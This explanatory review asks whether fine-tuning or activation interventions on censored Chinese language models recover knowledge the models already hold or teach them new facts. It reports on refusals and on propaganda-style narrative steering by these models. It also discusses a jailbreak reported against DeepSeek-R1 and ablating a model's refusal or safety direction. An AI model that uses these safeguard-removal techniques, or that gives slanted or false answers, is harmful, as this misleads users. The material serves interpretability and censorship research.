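# Removing Censorship from a Language Model by Fine-Tuning: Recovered Knowledge or New Teaching?

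## How a model can know an answer and not give it

Some language models refuse, deflect or answer falsely when asked about subjects their developers want them to avoid. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples, can often make them answer. The main examples are Chinese models. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) names Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax as model families whose developers train them to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the Falun Gong religious movement and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. These models are open-weight, which means anyone can download and alter their weights, the numbers that make up the model.

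It is less clear where the new answers come from. The original model may have held the facts all along, with fine-tuning only removing an obstacle. In that case, a small intervention is enough to undo the censorship, and the answers reflect the wide body of text on which the developer first trained the model. Alternatively, the fine-tuning data may have supplied the facts, and the model now repeats that data instead of what it was taught earlier. The answers are then only as reliable as whoever wrote the data, and somebody else could use the same method to install a different slant.

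Suppose a user asks a censored model what happened at Tiananmen Square in June 1989. A short correct answer is that the Chinese army crushed weeks of student-led protests in Beijing on the night of 3 to 4 June, using tanks and live fire, and killed civilians in numbers that remain disputed. The model may openly decline to discuss the matter, which is a refusal. It may instead talk about social stability and leave out the shooting, or deny that anyone died. Such answers, which replace or slant the facts toward an approved account, are narrative steering. Casademunt and colleagues found refusals, deflections and false claims in the models they examined, but also occasional correct answers on topics that the models usually falsify.

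### What pretraining stores and what instruction tuning changes

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. During pretraining, the model processes huge amounts of text and computes, at each position, a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The model acquires facts through these adjustments, without anyone entering them individually. If the text contains many passages about soldiers firing on crowds in Beijing in June 1989, weights that reflect the event predict those passages better, so training moves the weights in that direction. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave as an assistant. Saying that the model "knows" a fact is shorthand for saying that its weights hold information from which it can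 produce the fact. That information is spread across weights that also serve other predictions, so a developer cannot later remove it by deleting a single entry.

Instruction tuning turns the base model into a chatbot. Developers train it on prompts paired with the answers they want, and many then add a stage that rewards preferred answers. Most of this training teaches ordinary helpfulness, but a developer who must comply with censorship can also include examples that answer a question about June 1989 with a refusal or the official account.

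Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, describe compactly what such training does to the model's answers. Write p₀(y|x) for the probability that the base model gives answer y to prompt x, and R(x,y) for the reward that developers attach to that answer. If training also penalises distance from the base model, the best attainable new distribution is

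q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where β sets how tightly training holds the model to its starting point, and Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. The reward multiplies what was there before. Suppose, with invented figures, that the base model is 50 times as likely to give an accurate account of June 1989 as to refuse, and that developers reward the refusal by 8β more. Since exp(8) is about 2,981, the tuned model is now about 60 times as likely to refuse as to give the accurate account. The account still exists, and would turn up roughly once for every sixty refusals. If developers gave a false denial the same low reward as the accurate account, the odds between those two have not moved at all.

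This is suppression, a learned behaviour that keeps a model from stating something stored in its weights. The formula describes an ideal optimum, and real training can stray from it, so it shows only that suppression without deletion is possible. Some evidence suggests that it is also common. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that instruction-tuned models tend to revert toward their pretraining behaviour when fine-tuned further, a tendency they call elasticity. Models could hardly do this if instruction tuning had destroyed the pretraining distribution. The result concerns behaviour in general, though, and does not show that any particular fact survives.

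In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) compared 26 models with 1.53 million human survey responses from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. When a tuned model refused a question about values, its internal probabilities over the possible answers often matched the survey better than the answer it wrote freely. They conclude that the main mechanism is suppression rather than erasure. But they also identify cases where the stored information itself differs from what people in those countries reported, and argue that these need a different remedy. The same could be true of June 1989. If a base model absorbed mostly official accounts, its stored information would be slanted, and removing a refusal would only expose that slant.

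Slightly rewording a prompt can also reveal suppression. Willison (2024), in *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*, reports Leonard Lin's informal test of an earlier Alibaba Cloud model. When asked for Taiwan's political status, the model answered that Taiwan had never been a country, but when prompted with "Tell me about Taiwan", it replied that Taiwan had governed itself since 1949. The second reply shows that the first was not due to ignorance of Taiwan's self-government.

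Latent knowledge is information that a model's weights hold but its ordinary answers do not show, and elicitation is any method meant to bring it out. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) traces the problem of eliciting latent knowledge to work in 2021 by Christiano and colleagues, who contrasted a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, with a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. Political censorship is slightly different because the developer may have enough evidence about June 1989 but rewards an answer for reasons other than its truth.

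### Four states that look alike from outside

A missing or false answer about June 1989 is little evidence of what the model's weights contain. At least four conditions could produce such an answer, and further training would have to do something different in each case.

| State | What the weights hold about June 1989 | What further training would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known and suppressed | An accurate account, along with a learned tendency not to give it | Weaken that tendency; the data need contain no facts about the event |
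| Weakly known | Faint associations that usually lose to wrong ones | Strengthen the associations, most directly by training on the facts themselves |
| Overwritten | A false account where an accurate one used to be | Supply the accurate account again, perhaps helped by remnants of the old one |
| Never learned | Nothing about the event, or too little to answer with | Supply every fact |

Weak knowledge is easy to mistake for censorship, because a model can fail to produce a stored fact that nobody wanted to hide. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the passage leading up to it, either to continue or as context for a question. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four questions about it, in different wordings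 and in both directions (such as "Who played first at this club?" and "Where did this band play first?"). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25 to 33% of them without first generating intermediate reasoning. Such reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models stored but could not recall directly. So a model may well fail on a question about 1989, and succeed after a change in how it answers, even if censorship did not cause the failure.

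How much fine-tuning helps a model give a fact depends on how well the model knew it beforehand, and training on other facts does little for one it barely knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted facts by sampling answers from Google's PaLM 2-S base model. A fact was highly known if the model's most probable answer was right under all ten of their prompts, and maybe known if it was right under only some. It was weakly known if the model gave the right answer only under random sampling, and unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned the model on some facts and tested it on different ones. Final accuracy was between 6.5 and 17.2% on weakly known test facts and between 0.4 and 3.2% on unknown ones, depending on the training set and how long training lasted. Accuracy on highly known facts mostly stayed above 90%.

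Training on the weakly held facts works much better. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed a model through fine-tuning on pairs of medical terms and their identifier codes. The strongest predictor of how fast the model acquired a pair was whether it had latent knowledge of it, meaning that the pretrained model already held the pair but its most probable answer did not reliably show it. The terms for which the model had the most latent knowledge converged early, around the fourth to eighth pass through the data. Weak knowledge therefore falls between recovery and teaching, because the data state the answer but the training completes an association that began in pretraining.

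It is also hard to establish that a model never learned something. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open-weight models and trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to score answers as right or wrong. This internal score ranked correct answers above incorrect ones better than any score based on output probabilities, with an average relative gap of 40% (57% for Gemma, 14% for Llama). For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reported a milder effect, in which correct answers were often among the top-ranked tokens even when the model's output was "unsure". Picking out a right answer may be easier than producing it, and a model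 could separate plausible from implausible answers without much of what we ordinarily call knowledge. Still, repeated failure to answer is poor evidence that a model has stored nothing about the answer.

Overwriting is even harder to diagnose. The 2024 experiment on PaLM 2-S is weak evidence that it could happen. When Gekhman and colleagues trained the model only on unknown facts and stopped early, it got 95.6% of highly known test facts right. When they continued until it had fitted every training example, that figure fell to 55.8%, even though the training data contained none of those test facts, in true or falsified form. But researchers can't tell from accuracy whether the training deleted the facts or only made them harder to reach, and they would face the same ambiguity if a developer trained a model heavily on a false account of June 1989.

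### Recovery and teaching as testable claims

An answer is recovered if the model gives it after training on data from which it could neither learn nor infer that answer. It is taught if the model gives it only because the data stated it or made it possible to work out. Suppose someone fine-tunes a censored model on cooking questions and candid admissions of error, and the model then describes the army firing on crowds in Beijing. The model recovered that answer, because the training data could not have supplied it. If the data had included a page on the massacre, a correct answer would not show whether the model had memorised the page or already had the facts and needed only an example of stating them. Training on topic-free data, meaning data with none of the tested facts in it, can therefore demonstrate recovery. When the data contain the answers, a further comparison is needed to show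 that the model was taught them.

The word "infer" matters in this definition because a model might guess an answer that its fine-tuning examples never state. If the examples reward every answer that is critical of the Chinese government but never mention 1989, the model might still guess that the army used force that year. A yes-or-no question couldn't distinguish this guess from knowledge. Specific details are better evidence of knowledge because a general bias in the data wouldn't produce them. For example, the model might say that Zhao Ziyang lost the party leadership and was placed under house arrest, or that the protesters' statue was called the Goddess of Democracy.

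Li and Liu make a similar distinction for abilities in general. They define elicitation as raising the probability of behaviour that the model could already produce in practice, and creation as making new behaviour possible in practice. They warn against inferring which has occurred from the name of the training method, since training on demonstrations can do either, depending on what the demonstrations contain. "In practice" means within a finite budget. If an account of June 1989 appears once in a thousand samples, a researcher who draws thousands can find it, but a user who asks once is very unlikely to see it.

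Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to measure the difference. They point out that a latent ability and an absent one can score identically before training, so what separates them has to show up during it. Let ℓᵢ be the model's loss on training example i just before it trains on that example, n the number of examples, and L the finished model's average loss on fresh test examples. Their measure is

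EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L

Loss here is the number of bits needed to encode the correct label given the model's prediction, so EDL measures, in bits, how much generally useful information the model got from the training set. If the ability was latent, the early examples mainly identify which ability the task requires. Choosing among eight candidates, for example, takes three bits. Later examples add little, so EDL per example falls from the start. If the ability was absent, EDL per example may rise at first while training builds it. Donoway and colleagues preview a companion study in which these patterns appeared in arithmetic and reasoning tasks. In that study, teaching a model multiplication in one notation beforehand cut the information it later needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

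This scheme fits historical facts less well than multiplication, because one rule covers all multiplication problems but no rule yields the names of the people the authorities detained. Donoway and colleagues also caution that EDL measures improved prediction, not knowledge. For censored facts, the contents of the training data remain a more reliable guide.

Any such test must score correctness as well as willingness to answer, because fine-tuning can also make a model confabulate, giving fluent, specific answers that are made up. In the PaLM 2-S experiment, the model's performance on other questions fell almost linearly as it fitted more unknown facts during training. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a possible reason from related work, which is that after a model learns a new fact, the words of that answer become more probable even in unrelated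 contexts. A decensored model that names a general and a death toll may be drawing on pretraining, or may only have learned the style of confident answers.

### Adapters and their size

Many people fine-tune open-weight models by freezing the original weights and training an adapter, a small set of added weights. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A layer of the model contains a matrix W that turns an input vector x into an output Wx. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so the output becomes (W + BA)x. A reduces the input to a short list of numbers, whose length is the rank, and B expands that list back to full size. B usually starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original.

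A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 32, A has 32 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 32 columns, so each has 131,072 weights. Together they have 262,144, about 1.6% as many as W. A model has many such matrices, and each can have its own adapter. Since W stays frozen during training, removing the adapter restores the censored model exactly.

A LoRA adapter is small, but it can still store new facts, so its size does not show that what a tuned model now states about 1989 was there before. A few sentences about June 1989 take up very little space. In a thesis on efficient machine learning, Iofinova (2026) found with synthetic data that low-rank fine-tuning frequently did better than full fine-tuning at editing what a model knows, and Donoway and colleagues put the limit for teaching at one bit per adapter weight or more. A small adapter is what one would expect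 if suppression is a thin layer over intact knowledge, but it could also teach a short list of facts.

### "Digital archaeology" and how to test it

"Digital archaeology" is a descriptive label for the recovery view, which holds that fine-tuning uncovers knowledge the model learned in pretraining and instruction tuning then hid. It is not the name of an established theory. In *Generative AI Archaeology*, a blog post for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, Elliott uses a similar phrase more broadly to mean discovering hidden things about generative models, by luck or by exploiting their mathematical properties.

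The comparison to archaeology fits some results well. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Expand on Summaries Unearths Pretraining Texts*, researchers fine-tuned models to turn plot summaries into polished fiction, and the models began to reproduce substantial portions of books from their pretraining data. Long stretches of a published novel are nearly impossible to guess, so if the fine-tuning set did not contain them, pretraining is the only plausible source. Facts about 1989 are shorter and easier to come by, so a correct answer after fine-tuning is weaker evidence that the model had learned the fact beforehand. Three checks help determine whether it had.

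One check is to search the training data for the tested facts, for statements that imply them, and for answers written by another model, which can pass on that model's knowledge as well as its style. A data set may contain such material even if none of its subject headings mention the topic.

Another test is whether the model improves on held-out facts, which the experimenter kept out of the training data and used only for testing. If the data mention the shooting but not Zhao Ziyang's house arrest, a model that only learned what was in the data should improve only on the shooting. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues measured 0.4 to 3.2% accuracy on unknown facts, which is roughly what to expect when neither pretraining nor fine-tuning supplied the answer. A large gain on held-out facts would be hard to explain unless the model had already stored them or could infer them from the training data.

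The remaining check is to run the same fine-tuning on a model that never had the knowledge. Such models exist for other subjects. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for example, pretrained models on text filtered to remove a hazardous area of biology. For Tiananmen, the check would need a model pretrained without any text on the protests. If that model also named Zhao Ziyang after the fine-tuning, it would have learned the name from the fine-tuning data, and the same answer from a censored model would be no evidence of recovery.

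## Evidence before any retraining: what censored models say and what their internals show

Without retraining a censored model, researchers can collect some evidence about what it has stored. They can ask it many questions and study the answers, or inspect and alter the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Studies of answers leave little doubt that Chinese models censor, but they provide much less evidence about whether the censored facts are in the weights.

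### Audits of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek launched in January 2025, is a reasoning model, meaning it normally writes out its working before its final answer. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) assembled about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censors. They took sensitive topics from the archive of China Digital Times, a media organisation that preserves articles deleted from the Chinese internet. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote questions on these topics, and about nine-tenths of the final set came from Reddit and Twitter posts. The researchers dropped any prompt that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe, because they had found that an earlier collection of prompts about Chinese politics consisted largely of dangerous requests. They then kept only the prompts that R1 censored, so the figure of 10,030 does not measure how often R1 censors.

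R1 refused openly in 2.7% of these cases. In the other 97.3% it gave a template-like answer favourable to China. When asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification was certain. R1 skipped its reasoning in both kinds of response. Downloaded copies run locally behave the same way, so the behaviour is in the weights, which fine-tuning can change, and not only in a filter on DeepSeek's website.

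An answer that barely depends on the question draws on few facts, so we can learn little from it about which facts R1 has. The missing reasoning suggests that training attached a stock reply directly to certain topics. Suppression would look like this, but R1 could also have learned to give stock replies about events it knows nothing about. Naseh and colleagues also report a jailbreak, which is a way around a model's restrictions that leaves its weights unchanged. It worked on about 97.86% of their samples. If R1 then describes the shooting in Beijing accurately, and the prompt did not supply the details, it must have stored them. However, the bypass rate only measures how often answers are no longer censored, and some of those answers may be wrong.

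Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, examined what R1 includes in its reasoning but leaves out of its final answer. They took 646 topics from the same archive and asked R1, in Chinese and through DeepSeek's online service, to comment on each. Twelve topics produced no answer. For four of these, the service itself returned an error message, which no change to the model's weights would affect. For every other topic, at least one keyword from the prompt appeared in R1's reasoning, but in 72 cases (about 11%) the final answer contained none of those keywords. This never happened with 20 comparison topics, such as the blockage of the Suez Canal in 2021.

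Qiu and colleagues interpret the 72 cases as suppression of content that R1 had already worked through. But every keyword they counted came from the question. If a user asks R1 to comment on a protest, its name will naturally appear in the reasoning, whether or not R1 has stored any information about what happened there. The missing keywords therefore show that R1 changed the subject between its reasoning and its answer, but not what it had stored.

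To compare content more directly, they also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and had it write the answer that seemed to follow from it. Words such as "fact" and "transparency" often appeared in V3's version but not in R1's, while "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the Communist Party's newspaper, were more frequent in R1's. This comparison is limited because V3 has its own writing habits and possibly its own censorship, and because a word like "transparency" isn't a historical fact. On historical topics the two versions were similar, even though R1 had censored roughly a quarter of those topics. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning in these cases may already have strayed from the question, perhaps because of bias in the training text. Reading R1's reasoning is therefore least useful for historical topics such as June 1989.

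The censorship rates in these two studies are not comparable because Naseh and colleagues identify censorship by the absence of reasoning, while Qiu and colleagues can detect a dropped keyword only when R1 has reasoned first.

### Refusals and false answers across models

Comparing Chinese models with foreign ones makes it easier to distinguish censorship from ordinary ignorance. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) tested four Chinese and five American models in 2023 and 2025 with 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked individually, and events that censors had removed from social media. They generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

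When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60.23% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused 0 to 2.8% of the time. Pan and Xu also counted completely inaccurate answers, meaning those that missed the key components of the correct answer. These made up about 8 to 22% of the Chinese models' answers, with DeepSeek the highest, and 6 to 10% of those from the non-Chinese models in that comparison.

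Some of the inaccurate answers leave out the censored part of the subject. When asked about government censorship of the internet, one Chinese model said that the authorities manage the internet according to law and did not mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. In other answers, the model rejects the premise of the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a model replied that no official information in China identified him as a democracy activist. Either answer could come from a model that has learned more about the subject than its answer includes.

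One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom the Chinese government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology. This answer is harder to attribute to censorship, because following the official account of Liu would not lead a model to make him Japanese. The model may have learned very little about him and made up an answer, in which case removing its censorship would not supply the missing knowledge. Pan and Xu treat complete inaccuracy as a sign of censorship, but they acknowledge that limited training data and sparse knowledge can also cause it.

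Pan and Xu tried to find out whether training text alone could explain the gap between Chinese and American models. If it could, Chinese models should do much worse in Chinese than in English, because censorship has shaped Chinese-language text more. Refusals were more common in Chinese, but the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models also narrowed considerably on 30 less sensitive questions, which counts against the idea that the Chinese models were simply weaker. They stress that their study is observational and does not prove that regulation caused the censorship. Their language test also can't show what the models know, because it compared refusals, and a model can refuse to discuss an event whether or not it knows about it.

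Stronger evidence comes from a model that answers a question in one language and refuses it in another. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, studied nine open-weight models from five developers, including one from Microsoft as a Western comparison. GLM-Z1-9B, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, gave detailed and historically accurate answers to all 32 English questions on sensitive subjects, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. When asked in Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. Its weights were the same in both languages, so it had clearly stored facts about these subjects. Fine-tuning it to answer questions about Tiananmen in Chinese would not require teaching it new information about the event.

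### From refusal to narrative steering

Frank also compared three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models on 16 accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the answers, excluding refusals, on a scale from 1 (neutral information) to 5 (party talking points that deny established facts).

| Model | Released | Refusals | Average steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
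| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

Refusals rose and then disappeared across the three generations. The oldest model refused once, the middle one refused 25% of the questions, and the newest refused none. Frank summarises this as a fall in refusals from 25% to 0% across three generations, while narrative steering rose to its maximum, but that leaves out the oldest model's lower rate. With 16 questions, a single answer also changes the rate by more than six percentage points. In a separate screen of other models, Frank found that small samples can be misleading. With 8 questions, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 seemed to censor questions about China 88 percentage points more often than comparable questions about other countries, but with 32 questions the difference was 9 points.

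The steering scores are less reliable because Gemini tends to label answers evasive when people don't. In a related test, it labelled 43 answers politically evasive, and a human rater agreed on only 14. Gemini also rated two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers as short and scripted enough to resemble refusals. Nobody has checked the perfect scores of 5.00 against human judgement. Answers that people have read are safer evidence. In another set of Chinese-language answers, human reviewers found propaganda in 94% of those from Qwen2.5-7B and 78% of those from a small DeepSeek model, though neither model refused at all. They found none in the answers from GLM-4-9B, 88% of which were accurate. The trend across generations is therefore uncertain, but steering without refusal is common, and anyone who tests only for refusals will miss it.

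This affects how much an answer can reveal about stored knowledge. When a chatbot declines to discuss June 1989, its developers probably trained it to do so after pretraining. With narrative steering, instruction tuning may have taught the model to repeat the official account instead of an accurate one it had already learned, or the model may have learned the official account during pretraining and little else about the event.

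### When pretraining leaves little to recover

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, measured how much official material ends up in model training data. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text, for long word sequences shared with news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and roughly 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning political leaders and institutions, 3.28 to 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of this material.

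To test the effect of such text, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen little Chinese. After it was trained on only 6,400 state-scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Ordinary Chinese web text and other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had weaker effects. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that the original model called China an autocracy, whereas a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it democratic and cited the party's concept of "people's democracy".

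After this extra pretraining, Llama received only standard instruction tuning in English, so it produced narrative steering without anyone training it to avoid a topic. Something similar may happen in commercial models whose American developers have no obvious reason to favour Beijing. In a blinded comparison by Waight and colleagues, nine people compared such models' answers in Chinese and English, and rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 75.3% of the time.

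These experiments measured how favourable answers were, not whether models could recall particular events. A model trained on praise for the government may still retain an account of the shooting that it learned elsewhere. Other facts may be missing from the training data altogether. Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship have removed much material on subjects such as protests from Chinese-language text, leaving gaps in what models can learn from it. Chinese rules introduced in 2023 also require developers to ensure that their training data are lawful. According to China's internet regulator, BaiChuan stopped using questionable sources and adopted strict standards for collecting web text.

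If a developer excluded accurate accounts of June 1989 in every language from its training data, later training on data that doesn't mention the events could not recover them. GLM-Z1's English answers show that Zhipu, at least, did not do this. A model could also have learned an accurate account mainly from English text and an official one mainly from Chinese text. Decensoring it in Chinese would then mean changing which account it gives.

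### Recognising a sensitive topic

Audits only capture what a model says, so some researchers look for knowledge in its internal activity. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Qwen3-8B's hidden states have 4,096 numbers each. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to choose between two labels. Frank fitted such probes to 24 questions on politically sensitive subjects and 24 matched questions on other subjects. He calculated the probe's weights with the formula

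w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where each row of X is the hidden state for one question, y holds the labels (1 for sensitive and 0 for other), I is the identity matrix, and λ is a penalty that discourages large weights.

The probes classified all 48 questions correctly in every one of the nine models. But when Frank shuffled the labels at random, probes fitted to Qwen3-8B still got 100% in all but the earliest layers, so the perfect scores don't prove that the models contain a special detector for political sensitivity.

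A perfect score on the prompts used to fit a probe is no evidence about censorship, because a probe with enough weights can separate almost any two groups of prompts. If three points on a sheet of paper do not lie on one line, a straight line can separate them into any two groups. In more dimensions, the same is true of more points. Frank's probe could adjust 4,096 weights to satisfy only 48 conditions, so it could fit practically any labels. Probes that separated questions about food from questions about technology also scored 100%.

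A fairer test uses prompts that were not used to fit the probes. On these, the probes with shuffled labels fell to about 50%, the same as guessing, while those with the true labels scored between 73 and 100% across eight models. Frank also held out whole subjects, for instance fitting a probe on questions about Tibet, Xinjiang and other topics, then testing it on Tiananmen. In each model's best layer, accuracy averaged between 93.8 and 100%. These figures are somewhat flattering, because he chose the best layer after seeing the results and some tests involved only two questions. In a range of layers fixed beforehand, GLM-4-9B averaged 78.8%. Even so, the models evidently represent something that the sensitive questions have in common.

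This common element may not be sensitivity. The probe scored 99% on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the Western comparison, so whatever it detects can be present in a model that no Chinese developer trained to censor. The probe also separated the two kinds of question in Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, yet that model refused none of the political prompts in English and only 6.2% in Chinese. The comparison questions were about subjects other than the Communist Party, so the probe may largely be detecting that a question is about Chinese politics.

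The probe detects much less than knowledge of the facts. A model might class a question about Beijing on 4 June 1989 as sensitive because the date and place occur in similar contexts to other sensitive subjects, without storing who fired on whom. A probe for knowledge would have to distinguish true statements about the event from false ones of the same kind, as the classifier in *Inside-Out* did. Experiments in which censored models judge their own false answers also come closer to testing knowledge. Frank concludes that the models have the knowledge and a learned policy for expressing it, but his probes support only the claim that they recognise the subject. The rest of his conclusion depends on the results of his interventions.

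### Removing the political direction

For the intervention, Frank calculated the average hidden state for the sensitive questions and subtracted the average for the others. The result is a direction in the space of hidden states, which he called the political-sensitivity direction. He then removed the part of the model's hidden state along that direction as the model answered. This procedure adds no facts about June 1989 to the model, so a specific and correct account afterwards would be recovered knowledge.

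Frank reports that three of the four models he altered in this way, GLM-4-9B, a small DeepSeek model and Phi-4-mini, gave accurate answers. But his counts show only a small improvement. Of the 32 answers that human raters assessed, 15 were accurate before the intervention and 17 afterwards. Partly factual answers rose from five to seven, and evasive ones fell from six to four. Phi-4-mini was the Western comparison, and GLM-4-9B had already answered mostly accurately in Chinese. The intervention evidently left these models' knowledge intact, but it recovered very little that had been suppressed.

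Qwen3-8B is heavily censored, which made it a much better test, and it was the model that confabulated. It no longer refused, but only 1% of its 96 answers were accurate. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, when Mao briefly invited criticism in the 1950s. Frank says 72% of the answers contained a wrong event or a wrong date, but his breakdown gives 39% for wrong events and 20% for wrong dates, which add up to 59%. The total reaches about 72% only if it includes generic answers that lost the topic. Another 19% of the answers were garbled.

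Frank's explanation is that Qwen3-8B stores its knowledge of these events together with the signal that triggers censorship, so removing the signal damages the knowledge. Some evidence supports this. Removing an unrelated direction, such as one for formality, had little effect on refusals. When he removed a direction associated with refusing harmful requests, Qwen3-8B did not substitute any wrong events, so disturbing the model is not enough by itself to cause these errors. But none of its answers were fully accurate either.

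A simpler explanation is that the intervention also removed information about the subject. Frank calculated the political-sensitivity direction as the difference between questions about Tiananmen, Tibet or Xi Jinping and questions about other things, so it is bound to include that information as well as any signal to censor. Without the information, Qwen3-8B might still detect that the question concerns a famous violent event but describe the wrong one. The answers also came from a range of intervention strengths, the highest of which made the model less coherent, so some answers may reflect only that loss of coherence. This explanation doesn't account for why the other three models avoided the problem, but they also had less censorship to remove.

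On either explanation, the confabulation does not show that Qwen3-8B never learned what happened in June 1989, because a model that can no longer identify which event the user means cannot describe it, even if it has stored every detail. The experiment does not show that Qwen3-8B had learned it either, so the question remains open for the model that had the most to reveal.

Another result suggests that no single mechanism controls censorship across all topics. A direction calculated from Tiananmen questions removed nearly all refusals about Tiananmen. When Frank calculated a direction from a broader set of eight topics, it only reduced Qwen3-8B's refusals from 23.6% to about 18.4%. If the model learned partly separate refusal behaviors for different topics, training it to answer openly about one might do little for the others.

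### Political censorship and protective refusals

Frank also tested whether political censorship uses the same internal direction as refusals that protect against harm. He measured the overlap by the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The overlap was close to zero in bootstrap estimates for Qwen3-8B, the DeepSeek model, Phi-4-mini and Yi. In GLM-4-9B it reached 0.93 in an early layer when he used a narrow set of political questions, but only 0.16 with a broader set, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

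Estimates of this kind can be far off when they use few examples. Frank first put the overlap in Yi at 0.83, using eight pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, but it fell to 0.06 with 120 pairs. Small overlap also doesn't guarantee that the two behaviours are independent. Frank reports that removing the safety direction from Qwen3-8B removed its political censorship too, although by his own figures 58% of the resulting answers were still refusals or evasions. When he applied Qwen3-8B's political direction to GLM-4-9B, refusals barely changed, falling from five to four in 48 answers. So a method that removes political censorship from one developer's model and leaves its protective refusals alone may not do the same in another's, and may not have any useful effect there.

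### Refused survey questions as evidence of knowledge

*The Alignment Veto*, the comparison of models with surveys from the Middle East and North Africa, offers another way to look behind a refusal. Zahraei and colleagues asked models survey questions whose answers lie on a numbered scale. When a model refused, they looked at the probabilities it had assigned to each number on the scale at the start of its reply. They averaged the numbers, weighted by these probabilities, to get the answer ŷ that the model would have been expected to give. They then compared it with the average answer y that people in the country had given to the survey:

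score = 1 − |ŷ − y| / (highest option − lowest option)

On 29 questions about subjects such as religious tolerance and gender equality, the hidden answers behind refusals scored 0.718 on average, where 1 means perfect agreement, and the answers that models gave openly scored 0.690. The hidden answers scored higher in 19 of the 23 instruction-tuned models. However, each model's hidden and open answers came from different prompts, because a model either refused a given prompt or answered it. The difference of 0.028 is also small, corresponding to less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. On a wider set of 222 sensitive questions, the difference in average scores disappeared.

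The evidence that refusal covers up an existing answer is stronger than these scores suggest. Over successive stages of training, OLMo-32B, an open model, went from refusing 9.3% of sensitive questions to refusing 35.7%, while the answers it still gave became slightly more accurate. When Zahraei and colleagues weakened the internal direction that drives refusal, the model stopped refusing and wrote the answer that its probabilities had favoured. In another experiment on a single model, they took a question that the model answered about one country but refused to answer about another, and copied internal activity from the answered version into the refused one. This reversed the decision in 42 of 48 cases.

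What the refusals hid is a separate question. A model can know how Algerians answered a survey question, just as it can know a date. But when the score measures distance from the average answer, a model can also score well by being undecided. Suppose the average answer on a four-point scale was 3.1. A model that always answers 4 scores 0.70. A model that has no idea what people think and considers all four options equally likely has an expected answer of 2.5 and scores 0.80.

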